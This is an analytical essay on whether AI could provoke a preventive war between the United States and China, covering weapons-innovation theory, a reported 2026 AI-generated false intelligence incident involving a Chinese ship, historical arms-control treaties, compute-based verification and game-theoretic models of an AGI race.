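Kreps and Brundage disagree partly about how much hurrying adds to the danger in any one year. If the risk of war were 3 per cent a year and the ambiguous period lasted ten years, the total risk would be about 26 per cent. Shortening the period to two years would reduce the total only if the yearly risk stayed below about 14 per cent. So hurrying could be worse, as Brundage argues, even if Kreps is right that a long wait is dangerous.

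Kreps's proposal also depends on openness, but the collection's editors note that competitive pressure might make transparency and shared understanding less likely, even after AGI arrives. It is unclear when the ambiguous period would end, because experts disagree about what would count as AGI.

Openness about AI capabilities reduces the risk of war only if leaders overestimate how much AI is changing the balance of power. If Beijing learned that the United States really was about to gain a decisive advantage, it would have a stronger motive for a preventive attack.

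Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what decision-makers believe, and his argument applies whether progress is fast or slow. Brundage likewise warns that a government might feel an "imperative to strike first" if it thought a rival was close to neutralising its nuclear deterrent. An exaggerated sales pitch or a misleading test result could therefore be dangerous even if the technology behind it is harmless.

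### New weapons and old wars

Istomin argues that new weapons of any kind make war more likely, and rejects the older view that some technologies favour the attacker and others the defender. One reason is that armies use the same equipment to attack and to defend. Edward I of England, for example, built castles to conquer Wales, and the Soviet Union used tanks to defend its positions near Kursk.

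He also notes that people tend to see a weapon differently depending on who has it. Western writers mostly describe hypersonic missiles as a way to disarm an enemy, while Russian officials and experts describe them as a way to guarantee retaliation against a country with good missile defences. Chinese and American officials could easily disagree in the same way about an AI system that finds missile launchers.

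Istomin tested the theory on wars between European states from the late eighteenth to the mid-twentieth century and on Cold War crises between the superpowers. He found that significant technological change came before every large-scale war and peace coincided with technological stagnation.

The pattern is weaker evidence than it seems, because important new weapons appeared so often. If one appeared in seven of every ten decades, and five major wars broke out at random, there would be a 17 per cent chance (0.7⁵) that all five followed an innovation. The years from 1871 to 1914 also fit the pattern poorly. Armies and navies adopted smokeless powder, magazine rifles, quick-firing guns and dreadnoughts, yet the great powers did not fight each other in Europe.

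Istomin observes that weapons hardly changed in the first half of the nineteenth century, which included both the Napoleonic Wars and a long peace. He uses this against the older theory, but it is also a problem for his own. One could explain the Napoleonic Wars by earlier innovations, such as the lighter field guns that France introduced from 1765. But if a weapon can cause a war several decades after it appears, his theory could fit almost any war.

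The Cold War supports a weaker version of the claim. The crises over Berlin and Cuba came while atomic bombs and then long-range missiles were new, and both sides were unsure what they could get away with. None of them led to war between the superpowers, so new technology may help explain why crises happen, but not whether leaders step back from war.

Istomin thinks the danger is greatest when several new technologies create uncertainty at once. He is somewhat reassured that the weapons now emerging are at different stages of development. AI could make this less reassuring, since it may speed up work on drones, sensors, missiles and cyberweapons at the same time.

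### Overconfidence, and six reasons for war

Michael O'Hanlon, a defence specialist at Brookings, warns that AI could make leaders overconfident, and compares it with railways before 1914. That comparison may be poor, but overconfidence has started other wars. In February 2022, Russia sent columns towards Kyiv that were prepared for a short campaign, and the war went on for years.

AI might encourage such mistakes by making plans look more precise than they are. A program could run a million simulated battles and report a 93 per cent chance of victory, but if every simulation wrongly assumed that the enemy's radios would fail, running more of them would not correct the error. AI could also correct a leader's optimism by listing a plan's weak points when advisers are too frightened to mention them.

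Misjudgement could play a part in four of the six paths from AI to war that the RAND researchers Burdette, Mueller, Mitre and Hoak assessed in 2025. A state may follow bad advice from AI, attack because it wrongly thinks it has gained an advantage, start a preventive war over a decline that isn't coming, or overestimate how much AI has reduced the downsides of aggression. The other two paths, accidents and attempts to distract the public from trouble at home, don't require a mistake about the balance of power.

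The researchers doubt that any of the six would directly cause a major war, because other restraints remain. Nuclear deterrence is the strongest of these against a deliberate attack, since even an overconfident leader can see what retaliation would mean. It does less to prevent a first clash at sea or in the air when nobody intends a war. In those encounters, much depends on whether people check their software's output.

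### The Chinese ship

CNN revealed the near miss with the Chinese cargo ship on 18 September 2026, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). Lillis and Cohen wrote that the false report of nuclear weapons components on board had circulated across the US military that spring, during the war with Iran.

Feng (2026), in *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*, summarises CNN's account of how the report came about. The analyst used a chatbot to combine public information with secret signals intelligence about the ship's manifest, then used AI again to turn the result into a formal report. Military aircraft were already in the air and a boarding party was preparing when officials looked at the report more closely and found the error.

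According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, the finished document looked like any other intelligence report, and commanders treated it as accurate. AI therefore produced both the false conclusion and the professional appearance that made people trust it. The analyst could have caught the mistake by checking the conclusion against the manifest, but did not.

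All the published accounts depend on CNN, so their agreement does not confirm the story. CNN relied on four anonymous sources and could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. According to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), CNN did not specify what the ship was really carrying or where it was going, and US Central Command did not immediately comment.

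Three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, responded to the story by asking for investigations. In their letter, quoted in IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026), they attribute the false intelligence to Special Operations Command Pacific and refer only to "potential AI-hallucination". They cited press reports and released no evidence of their own. The main facts are plausible and no published account contradicts them, but officials have not yet confirmed them.

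On these facts, American commanders were wrong about a ship's cargo, but nobody misjudged which country was stronger. The commanders were wrong because someone passed on faulty AI output without checking it, and they would have made the same mistake even if AI had not changed the military balance. The episode is therefore evidence for the danger of bad advice and accidents, but it doesn't support the argument about power shifts or Kreps's worry about hidden capabilities.

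It does show how a mistake about power could arise. An analyst might use the same methods to estimate how far China's secret models had advanced. Officials would find it much harder to check a claim about software inside a guarded data centre than a claim about cargo, which they can check against a manifest or by opening the containers.

One of CNN's sources said the false report "almost started a war". Biddle argues that the incident could have led to human extinction. For that to happen, the Americans would have had to board the ship, China would have had to respond with force, and both governments would have had to let the fighting escalate into nuclear war. Each step is possible, but earlier incidents suggest that at least one of them usually doesn't happen.

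In 1993, American officials said that a Chinese freighter, the *Yinhe*, was taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. US warships followed it for weeks, until inspectors searched it in a Saudi port and found no such ingredients. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. Washington blamed outdated maps, an explanation China did not accept. Both incidents caused lasting anger in China but no fighting between the two countries. They show that intelligence services could make such mistakes without AI.

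AI changes how quickly people can produce convincing reports, and perhaps how many false ones reach commanders. CNN's sources said comparable errors had happened before, and that the armed services had no common guidelines for catching AI mistakes in choosing targets. Even if reviewers caught 95 per cent of dangerous errors, there would be a 64 per cent chance that at least one error out of twenty would get past them.

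The senators' letter also cites reports that an AI targeting system used outdated map data in an American strike on Minab, in Iran. The Pentagon has few people to look for such problems across the department. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, reports that the office charged since 2022 with overseeing the department's responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten authorised positions by February 2026, shortly before the incident with the ship.

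The Chinese reaction was fairly calm in Feng's article for the Global Times, which the Communist Party controls. The experts it quoted called for cooperation on AI safety. They were responding to an operation that the Americans had called off months earlier. Beijing would have found it much harder to stay calm if Chinese sailors had died in the boarding.

### How smaller wars could draw in great powers

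The ship was in danger because the United States was fighting Iran, not because of any dispute with China. A war between smaller states, or between a great power and a smaller one, brings armed forces close to a rival's ships, aircraft and advisers, and leaves commanders less time to check what they believe.

The Korean War is the clearest example since 1945. In October 1950 General Douglas MacArthur told President Truman that China was unlikely to enter the war and could get no more than 60,000 men across the Yalu river. Chinese troops crossed at night and hid during the day. By late November about 300,000 of them were in Korea, and the United States was at war with China. American leaders had misjudged both China's resolve and the size of the army it had already sent into Korea.

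Allies can also draw great powers into war, as Kim and Morrow argue happened in 1914 and 1939. AI might give a great power less time to decide whether to defend an ally. In 2020, Azerbaijan defeated Armenia in six weeks with the help of drones. Russia, Armenia's ally, stayed out of the fighting and arranged a ceasefire. If better AI let one side win in six days, the other side's protector might have to choose between intervening at once and accepting the loss, with little reliable information about either side's strength.

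Smaller wars can correct mistakes about new weapons by showing how the weapons perform in battle. But observers may draw the wrong lessons, as the Austrians did after seeing the Prussian needle gun in use in 1864. A government that watched AI-guided drones defeat a poorly equipped army might expect them to do equally well against a great power that could jam their signals.

The superpowers often kept such wars limited. Soviet pilots secretly fought American ones over Korea, and Washington knew but kept quiet because publicity would have increased the pressure to retaliate. That restraint depended on officials who recognised what they were seeing and chose not to act on it. A system that identifies and attacks targets automatically would need instructions for such cases in advance, and the people writing them would have to foresee which Russian or Chinese forces might turn up in someone else's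 war.

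## Rules, verification and credible promises

The United States and China would have less to fear from each other's AI if they could agree on limits and check that both sides kept them. The third premise of the preventive-war argument is that they cannot, because no rule or promise can restrain the winner of a power shift. In a stronger version of this premise, a control vacuum lasts until a war decides who makes the rules. Battleships and nuclear weapons are useful test cases because governments eventually limited both by treaty.

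### The naval treaties of 1922–36

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were competing to build battleships. In November 1921 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by proposing that the three countries scrap 66 capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers), some of them still unfinished. The resulting treaty of February 1922 allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of capital ships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. The five powers also agreed to start almost no new capital ships for ten years.

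The United States, the rising naval power, gave up the most under the Washington Naval Treaty because it could have outbuilt everyone else. Other governments could believe its promise because breaking it would have taken years and outsiders could watch the shipyards, as they had in the Dreadnought race. The signatories therefore managed without inspectors. A signatory that wanted to leave had to give two years' notice.

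Japan's navy wanted 70 per cent of the American tonnage and got 60. Tokyo accepted this partly because the United States and Britain promised not to add fortifications or naval bases on most of their islands in the western Pacific, including Guam and the Philippines. Even a large American fleet would have struggled to fight near Japan without such bases.

The limits held fairly well. Italy and Japan built some cruisers that exceeded the 10,000-ton limit by more than a tenth, but no country secretly built a battleship. In 1930 the United States, Britain and Japan agreed in London to limit smaller warships too. Many Japanese officers found the terms humiliating, and that November a nationalist shot the prime minister, Osachi Hamaguchi.

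In December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty, which lapsed at the end of 1936, five years before the attack on Pearl Harbor. Japan's expansion had begun with the seizure of Manchuria in 1931, and leaving the treaty was more a symptom of that expansion than a cause. Leaving also made Japan weaker. The treaty had held the United States to a naval ratio that Japan could not sustain in an open race, and by 1941 the Japanese navy expected its relative strength to fall by half or more within three years. The end of the treaty also allowed the United States to strengthen the Philippines, which General Sugiyama gave as one of the reasons to attack soon.

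Even so, the other powers had plenty of warning. The *Yamato*, the first battleship Japan built after the treaty, entered service in December 1941, seven years after Japan gave notice.

The Washington conference had less success with aircraft. Its experts concluded that limiting the number of aircraft would not work, because a country could convert commercial planes to military use. The treaty limited the tonnage of aircraft carriers but not the number of aircraft, and two decades later Japanese carrier aircraft sank four American battleships at Pearl Harbor.

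### The Baruch Plan and the nuclear treaties

In June 1946, during the American nuclear monopoly, the financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan for atomic energy to the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous activity, from mining uranium to running reactors, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union replied that all countries should ban and destroy atomic weapons first and agree on controls later.

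Each side wanted the other to take the first risk. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory to inspectors and given up its bomb project while the United States still had bombs. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have destroyed its bombs without knowing whether the Soviet Union was building its own. The Soviet Union was in fact building one, and its first reactor started up on 25 December 1946. A few days later, a United Nations commission approved the American plan, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan was never adopted.

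For the next seventeen years hardly any rule limited nuclear weapons. The agreements that followed the Cuban crisis were much narrower than Baruch's plan.

- In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, all of which they could detect from a distance. They left out underground tests because Washington wanted seven inspections a year and Moscow offered no more than three.
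- Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The five countries that had tested bombs kept theirs.
- In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union froze their numbers of long-range missile launchers and limited missile defences to two sites each. They relied on satellites to check compliance and promised not to interfere with each other's.

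By limiting missile defences, each superpower promised to remain vulnerable to the other. The promise was believable for much the same reason as the limit on battleships. A national defence needed huge radars that took years to build, and in 1983 American satellites found an unfinished one near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, at a site the treaty did not allow. The Soviet Union eventually admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle the radar. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

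### Whether war fills a control vacuum

Both histories count against the claim that only war can fill a control vacuum. Negotiators limited battleships in peacetime, though with a world war fresh in their minds, and limited nuclear weapons without a war between the superpowers. War has sometimes produced rules as well. The victors of 1918 imposed limits on Germany's army and navy, but Hitler openly rejected them in 1935, so they lasted about as long as the limits the naval powers negotiated.

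The timing of the treaties gives the third premise more support. By 1972 the Soviet Union had at least as many long-range missiles as the United States, so neither side had to give up a large lead. In 1946, when the United States had a lead and the Soviet Union was trying to end it, the talks failed. A treaty signed after the balance of power has settled cannot prevent a war while that balance is shifting. Treaties had almost nothing to do with American restraint between 1946 and 1963.

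The Washington Naval Treaty is the best counterexample, since the United States gave up a lead it was about to gain. But the treaty depended on large warships being slow to build and hard to hide.

### Telling military uses from civilian ones

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for treaties, based on a broader theory of which weapons states can limit. Their paper, *Dual Use Deception*, argues that dual use alone cannot explain why some treaties succeed and others fail, because nearly all technology is dual-use to some degree. They look instead at two characteristics of each technology.

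*Distinguishability* is how easily an outsider can tell a military use of a technology from a civilian one. It depends on physical features such as size, on whether the two versions are developed differently, and on where and how states deploy them. A battleship is easy to tell from a cargo ship, but many military drones look just like civilian ones. When the two uses look alike, states need more intrusive monitoring to detect cheating.

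*Integration* is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspectors of a widely used technology can learn about much more than the weapons a treaty covers. For example, an inspector counting battleships in a shipyard can also see submarines and commercial designs. The more an inspection discloses, the less a state will want to allow it.

| | Narrow range of uses | Wide range of uses |
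|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles: few obstacles to a treaty | Warships and aircraft: inspections reveal too much, but states need few of them |
| Hard to tell apart | Nuclear technology: states need intrusive inspections, but these reveal little else | Drones, cyberweapons and space systems: the "dead zone" |

Vaynman and Volpe applied this scheme to 24 military technologies and found that states had failed to reach agreements on almost all of those in the dead zone. For instance, the superpowers tried and failed to limit anti-satellite weapons during the Cold War. The scheme also fits the treaties above. The naval powers did without inspectors, states could count missile silos by satellite, and countries let the IAEA into their nuclear plants because a reactor reveals little about an army or air force.

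The theory holds other influences constant, so it does not predict that every easily verified weapon will have a treaty. Biological weapons fit the theory less well, because most countries banned them in 1972 even though the same laboratories can make vaccines and pathogens. But the ban had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge programme in breach of it for years. A treaty in the dead zone is therefore possible, but it may restrain only the countries that intend to keep it.

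Vaynman and Volpe argue in their chapter for Kreps and colleagues that AI does badly on both counts, because armies and businesses use the same models for a vast range of tasks. They reject the popular idea of an "IAEA for AI" because inspectors might have to see algorithms, training data and plans for using a system.

They also expect AI to make other weapons harder to limit. A warship without a crew needs no cabins or life support, so a navy could hide missile launchers on an automated cargo ship. Software for a fleet of farm drones could direct a swarm in battle after a little retraining. AI could therefore weaken even the kind of naval limits that worked in 1922.

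### A cartel of states and companies

Vaynman and Volpe think the difference between military and civilian technology can change. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union launched satellites and nuclear missiles from similar sites. By the 1970s they had moved missiles into remote underground silos to protect them, while civilian rockets still stood on open launch pads. Each country could then use satellites to tell the two apart, although neither had made the change for the sake of arms control.

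States could do something similar with AI on purpose. Vaynman and Volpe propose a "cartel" of the leading states and companies that would set common standards for AI in weapons. Members might put cryptographic marks in military AI, run it on special chips and separate networks, and require it to record its reasoning in a form people can check. They would audit one another and sell advanced military AI only to countries that adopted the same standards. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which exporting countries agree on conditions for selling nuclear technology, works in a similar way.

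Companies might join a standards scheme for commercial reasons. American chemical firms supported the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because being excluded from regulated markets could have cost them $600 million a year. Buyers pay more for wood with a recognised environmental certificate. Under the Kimberley Process, diamond companies benefit from customs checks by 86 countries that they could not organise themselves. AI companies want military contracts and would rather help write the standards than be shut out.

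A mark on a weapon, however, proves only that the marked system is military. A state that wanted to cheat would leave the mark off, and its rivals would still have to search civilian data centres for unmarked systems. Armed forces may also be reluctant to make their best software easier to recognise.

Vaynman and Volpe argue that a cartel can work only if the incentive to cheat stays low enough. This requires that no one can keep a secret advantage for long and that no such advantage is very large. In particular, the first state to reach AGI must not gain a massive ability to eliminate its rivals. These conditions nearly rule out the power shift that the preventive-war argument is about. The cartel might reduce deception in an ordinary arms race, but it would offer little protection if leaders expected AI to be decisive.

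Some of their other assumptions from 2025 have held up poorly. AI depends on chips from one Taiwanese manufacturer, so it is easier to monitor than they suggested when they wrote that it lacks the choke points of technologies that rely on specialised factories. But they also expected companies to publicise their breakthroughs, and companies' secrecy about their best models makes monitoring harder.

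### Counting chips when algorithms improve

Hopes for verifying limits on AI rest largely on chips. Without reading any code, inspectors can count the chips in a data centre and estimate how much computation it could have done. This would limit how much has to be disclosed, much as satellites did in verifying limits on missiles. But the method works only if the amount of computation is a good guide to what a model can do.

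Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer of Anthropic, gives reasons to doubt that in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He writes that better algorithms have contributed more than extra compute to recent gains in capability. President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Most of the models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that were the most capable of their time, took fewer, so a treaty with the same threshold would have missed them.

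Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that developers need about six times less training compute each year to reach the same capability. Suppose a treaty required inspections at any site with 100,000 advanced chips because training a dangerous model took that many. Two years later, about 2,800 chips could train an equally capable model in the same time (100,000/36), and a year after that, fewer than 500 could. The states would have to lower the threshold every year, and inspectors would soon be visiting ordinary businesses and universities.

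A secret algorithm could also offset a large disadvantage in chips. At Epoch AI's rate, a country whose methods were 13 months ahead could match a rival with seven times as much compute. Inspectors who counted chips would think the country was far behind. They could correct the mistake only by seeing the algorithm, but a rival might be able to copy it from a description short enough to memorise.

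Counting chips would still be useful. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since researchers need it to test new ideas. Compute also limits how many copies of a model a country can run, so inspectors could roughly estimate the most AI a country could use at once, even if they could not rule out a breakthrough.

AI companies have begun to look for other measures. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before its later training. They would promise not to cross each limit until they had become better at understanding and monitoring AI. Kaplan welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's figures, but pointed out that pretraining loss does not reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which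 models learn to write code and solve problems. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ greatly in how well they hack.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests tracking how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators inside access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. The evaluation organisation METR has already tried something similar, and its experience illustrates the conflict between detection and disclosure. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the assessors could publish their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it wanted to keep out information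 that could help other developers. METR was there by invitation and comes from the same country, so a Chinese inspector would presumably see much less.

### Promises that a stronger state would keep

Even if rivals cannot verify what AI capabilities the United States has, it might still reassure them about what it would do. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince other states that it would not use a decisive strategic advantage to destroy their independence. The paper claims that fear of such an advantage could lead to a preventive attack, but does not claim that the advantage is possible.

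They identify two obstacles. First, AI might make the United States so powerful that penalties which look large today no longer matter to it. Voters, allies and trading partners can punish a broken promise only if the government still needs them. Second, intentions change. A president who sincerely promises restraint may be out of office by the time the country gains the advantage, or may find dominance more attractive once it is within reach.

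Ordinary gestures of goodwill are therefore weak evidence of restraint. Suppose the United States would lose 20 in a preventive war started by its rival. An aggressive American government would gain 100 by dominating that rival, while a restrained one would gain nothing. A restrained government would accept a loss of up to 20 to make a gesture that averted the war. An aggressive one would accept a loss of up to 120, since it would avoid the war and also gain from domination, so it would be willing to imitate any gesture that a restrained government would make.

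A penalty that applies only if the United States breaks its promise works better, because an honest government never incurs it. In this example, the penalty has to exceed 100 to deter an aggressive government. Public promises, a larger role for Congress in decisions to use force and rules for secret weapons programmes would all add to the penalty, but probably not enough on their own.

Patell and Guest also consider ways to make domination physically difficult. American developers could train their models to refuse to help violate another country's sovereignty. But training does not reliably control what models do, and outsiders could not rule out a secret model without the restriction. A restricted model might also help invent a weapon that worked without the model, or design an unrestricted successor.

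A more practical suggestion is to put some American chips in a country the United States does not control. American companies would use them remotely, and the host could destroy them if Washington broke its promise. Chips are valuable and easy to count, and their owner could keep using them indefinitely. But the host would have to be willing to act against a far stronger country, and the chips would have to be worth more to Washington than domination. Patell and Guest think American politicians are now far from accepting this or their other ambitious ideas, such as weapons that can fire only in response to an attack.

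The Washington treaty contained a simpler promise of this kind. The United States agreed not to build major new bases in Guam and the Philippines, which made an attack on Japan harder for years to come, whatever a later president might want. AI policy has no obvious equivalent, because software needs no bases and companies can copy it in minutes.

Promises that only partly reassure a rival may still prevent an attack when the decision is close. Suppose Chinese leaders see a 50 per cent chance that AI can bring a decisive advantage, a 60 per cent chance that the United States would get it first, and an 80 per cent chance that it would then dominate China. Together these imply a 24 per cent chance of domination. If the leaders expect a preventive attack to succeed but to do China a fifth as much harm as domination, attacking would be better than waiting. If American promises reduced the 80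 per cent estimate to 60 per cent, the chance of domination would fall to 18 per cent, and waiting would be better.

### Mueller's three approaches

In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller starts from the attacker's decision and sorts the ways to avert an attack on an AI programme into three approaches.

*Protect and preempt* means making an attack unlikely to succeed, by hiding and dispersing facilities, strengthening defences and keeping spare capacity. It can also include destroying the rival's means of attack, which could itself start a war. A state can protect itself without trusting its rival, but it has to pay in advance and cannot protect everything. Protection also works badly against cheap attacks. If a cyberattack costs 1 and success is worth 200, a rational attacker will try it even with a 1 per cent chance of success.

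*Threaten and respond* means promising retaliation. This should deter bombing, because the victim would know who did it and might respond with great force. The threat is less convincing against a small act of sabotage, because hardly anyone would expect nuclear retaliation for it, and weaker still if the attacker thinks it can stay anonymous.

*Reassure and reward* means making peace more attractive. The two countries could share some technology, let their companies work together or be more open about their plans. Mueller cites Japan in 1941 as a state that attacked out of desperation, and thinks Chinese leaders who expected a decisive defeat in the AI race might be similarly desperate. He argues that rewards work best when they continue for as long as the other side behaves well, since a state that already has its reward has less reason to keep the peace.

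The approaches can undermine one another. A state that leaves its data centres exposed to reassure its rival, as supporters of MAIM want, cannot also protect them as well as possible. Sharing technology may reduce suspicion but also help the rival to attack. Mueller therefore favours measures with few side effects, such as spare capacity and better ways to identify the source of a cyberattack. He also advises the leading country not to exaggerate the military potential of AGI. The American government can only partly prevent such exaggeration, because AI companies attract investors by making large claims.

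Frelinger and Mueller build on the protective approach in their "AGI Rideout" strategy. In nuclear planning, to ride out an attack means to survive it and still be able to respond. The United States would make its AI industry hard to cripple and prepare countermeasures against whatever new military AI its rivals produced. Its aim would be to avoid disaster however the AI race turned out, rather than to win the race or slow it down. Washington can pursue this strategy without China's agreement and without knowing how advanced Chinese AI is. But the strategy reassures Beijing only about attacks that China might otherwise fear as retaliation for its own weakness in AI, and does not limit what the United States could do with a lead.

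Mazarr also proposes that the United States and China formally commit not to attack each other's AI programmes. He accepts that the two countries trust each other too little for such promises to be enough, but sees them as a basis for further steps.

### When cooperation is stable

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND paper, uses a small model to separate the cases in which two countries could keep an agreement from those in which both would break it. Each country chooses between careful and accelerated development. The first to reach AGI gains A and the other gains B. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents the danger of accidents, misuse or war. A careful country has probability x of beating one that accelerates, and if both choose the same speed, each has an even chance.

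Racing is the better choice whatever the other country does when

(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c.

The left side is what a country gains by racing while its rival is careful. If A is 100, B is 40 and x is 0.3, this gain is 12. The table gives each country's expected payoff for a small and a large shared danger.

| Shared danger (c) | Both careful | Racing alone | Careful while the rival races | Both race |
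|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 70 | 77 | 53 | 65 |
| 20 | 70 | 62 | 38 | 50 |

When c is 5, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma: each races even though both would do better by being careful. When c is 20, neither has a reason to abandon an agreement that the other is keeping. But a country that expects its rival to race should still race, because it suffers the shared danger either way. Awareness of the danger therefore makes an agreement possible, and verification lets each side rely on it.

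Abraham and colleagues also consider a race that continues until somebody reaches AGI, which lets each country punish a breach by racing from that point on. Suppose c is 5 again, and each year before AGI arrives a country earns 3 if both are careful, 2 if both race, and 4 if it races alone. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving each year, both countries do better to keep the agreement. Above about 43 per cent, each does better to break it, because the race may end before the punishment matters. An agreement that is stable while AGI seems distant can therefore collapse as AGI approaches. The threat of punishment also requires each country to notice a breach.

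In another RAND model, by contrast, repetition makes the rivalry worse. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models two countries that can sabotage each other. In a single round, both do so, although cooperation would bring the highest growth. Adding "wonder weapons" or the possibility of a first strike makes the situation even less stable. Cooperation becomes possible once the model includes growing dangers to both countries, such as misuse or loss of control.

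Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries judge the benefits and dangers in the same way. If China thought c was large and the United States did not, China would prefer an agreement but could not expect the United States to keep one.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that when Xi Jinping visited the White House on 24 September 2026, he urged safeguards on AI while Trump resisted curbs. The leaders still agreed to set up a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The White House said they also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of artificial intelligence.

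Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. On his return, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how the agreement would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

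Biden and Xi had made a narrower commitment in November 2024. After they met in Peru, both governments' written accounts said that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The 2026 agreement covers far more decisions, but no text has been published, so outsiders cannot tell what counts as human involvement. For example, it is unclear whether an officer who approves a hundred targets an hour on a computer's advice would be involved enough. The two countries also could not easily check whether each other's drones wait for human approval, since a software change could remove that step.

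The third premise would still hold even with a detailed agreement on human involvement. Such an agreement would make accidents and automatic escalation less likely, but a preventive war would be a human decision anyway, and nothing announced in September or November limits how powerful either country's AI may become or what that country may do with a lead. The safety channel could help in a case like that of the Chinese cargo ship, if American officers used it before boarding. The superpowers' hotline of June 1963 did not limit any weapons either. They signed the test ban less than two months later, after five years of negotiating over tests and working out how to detect them.
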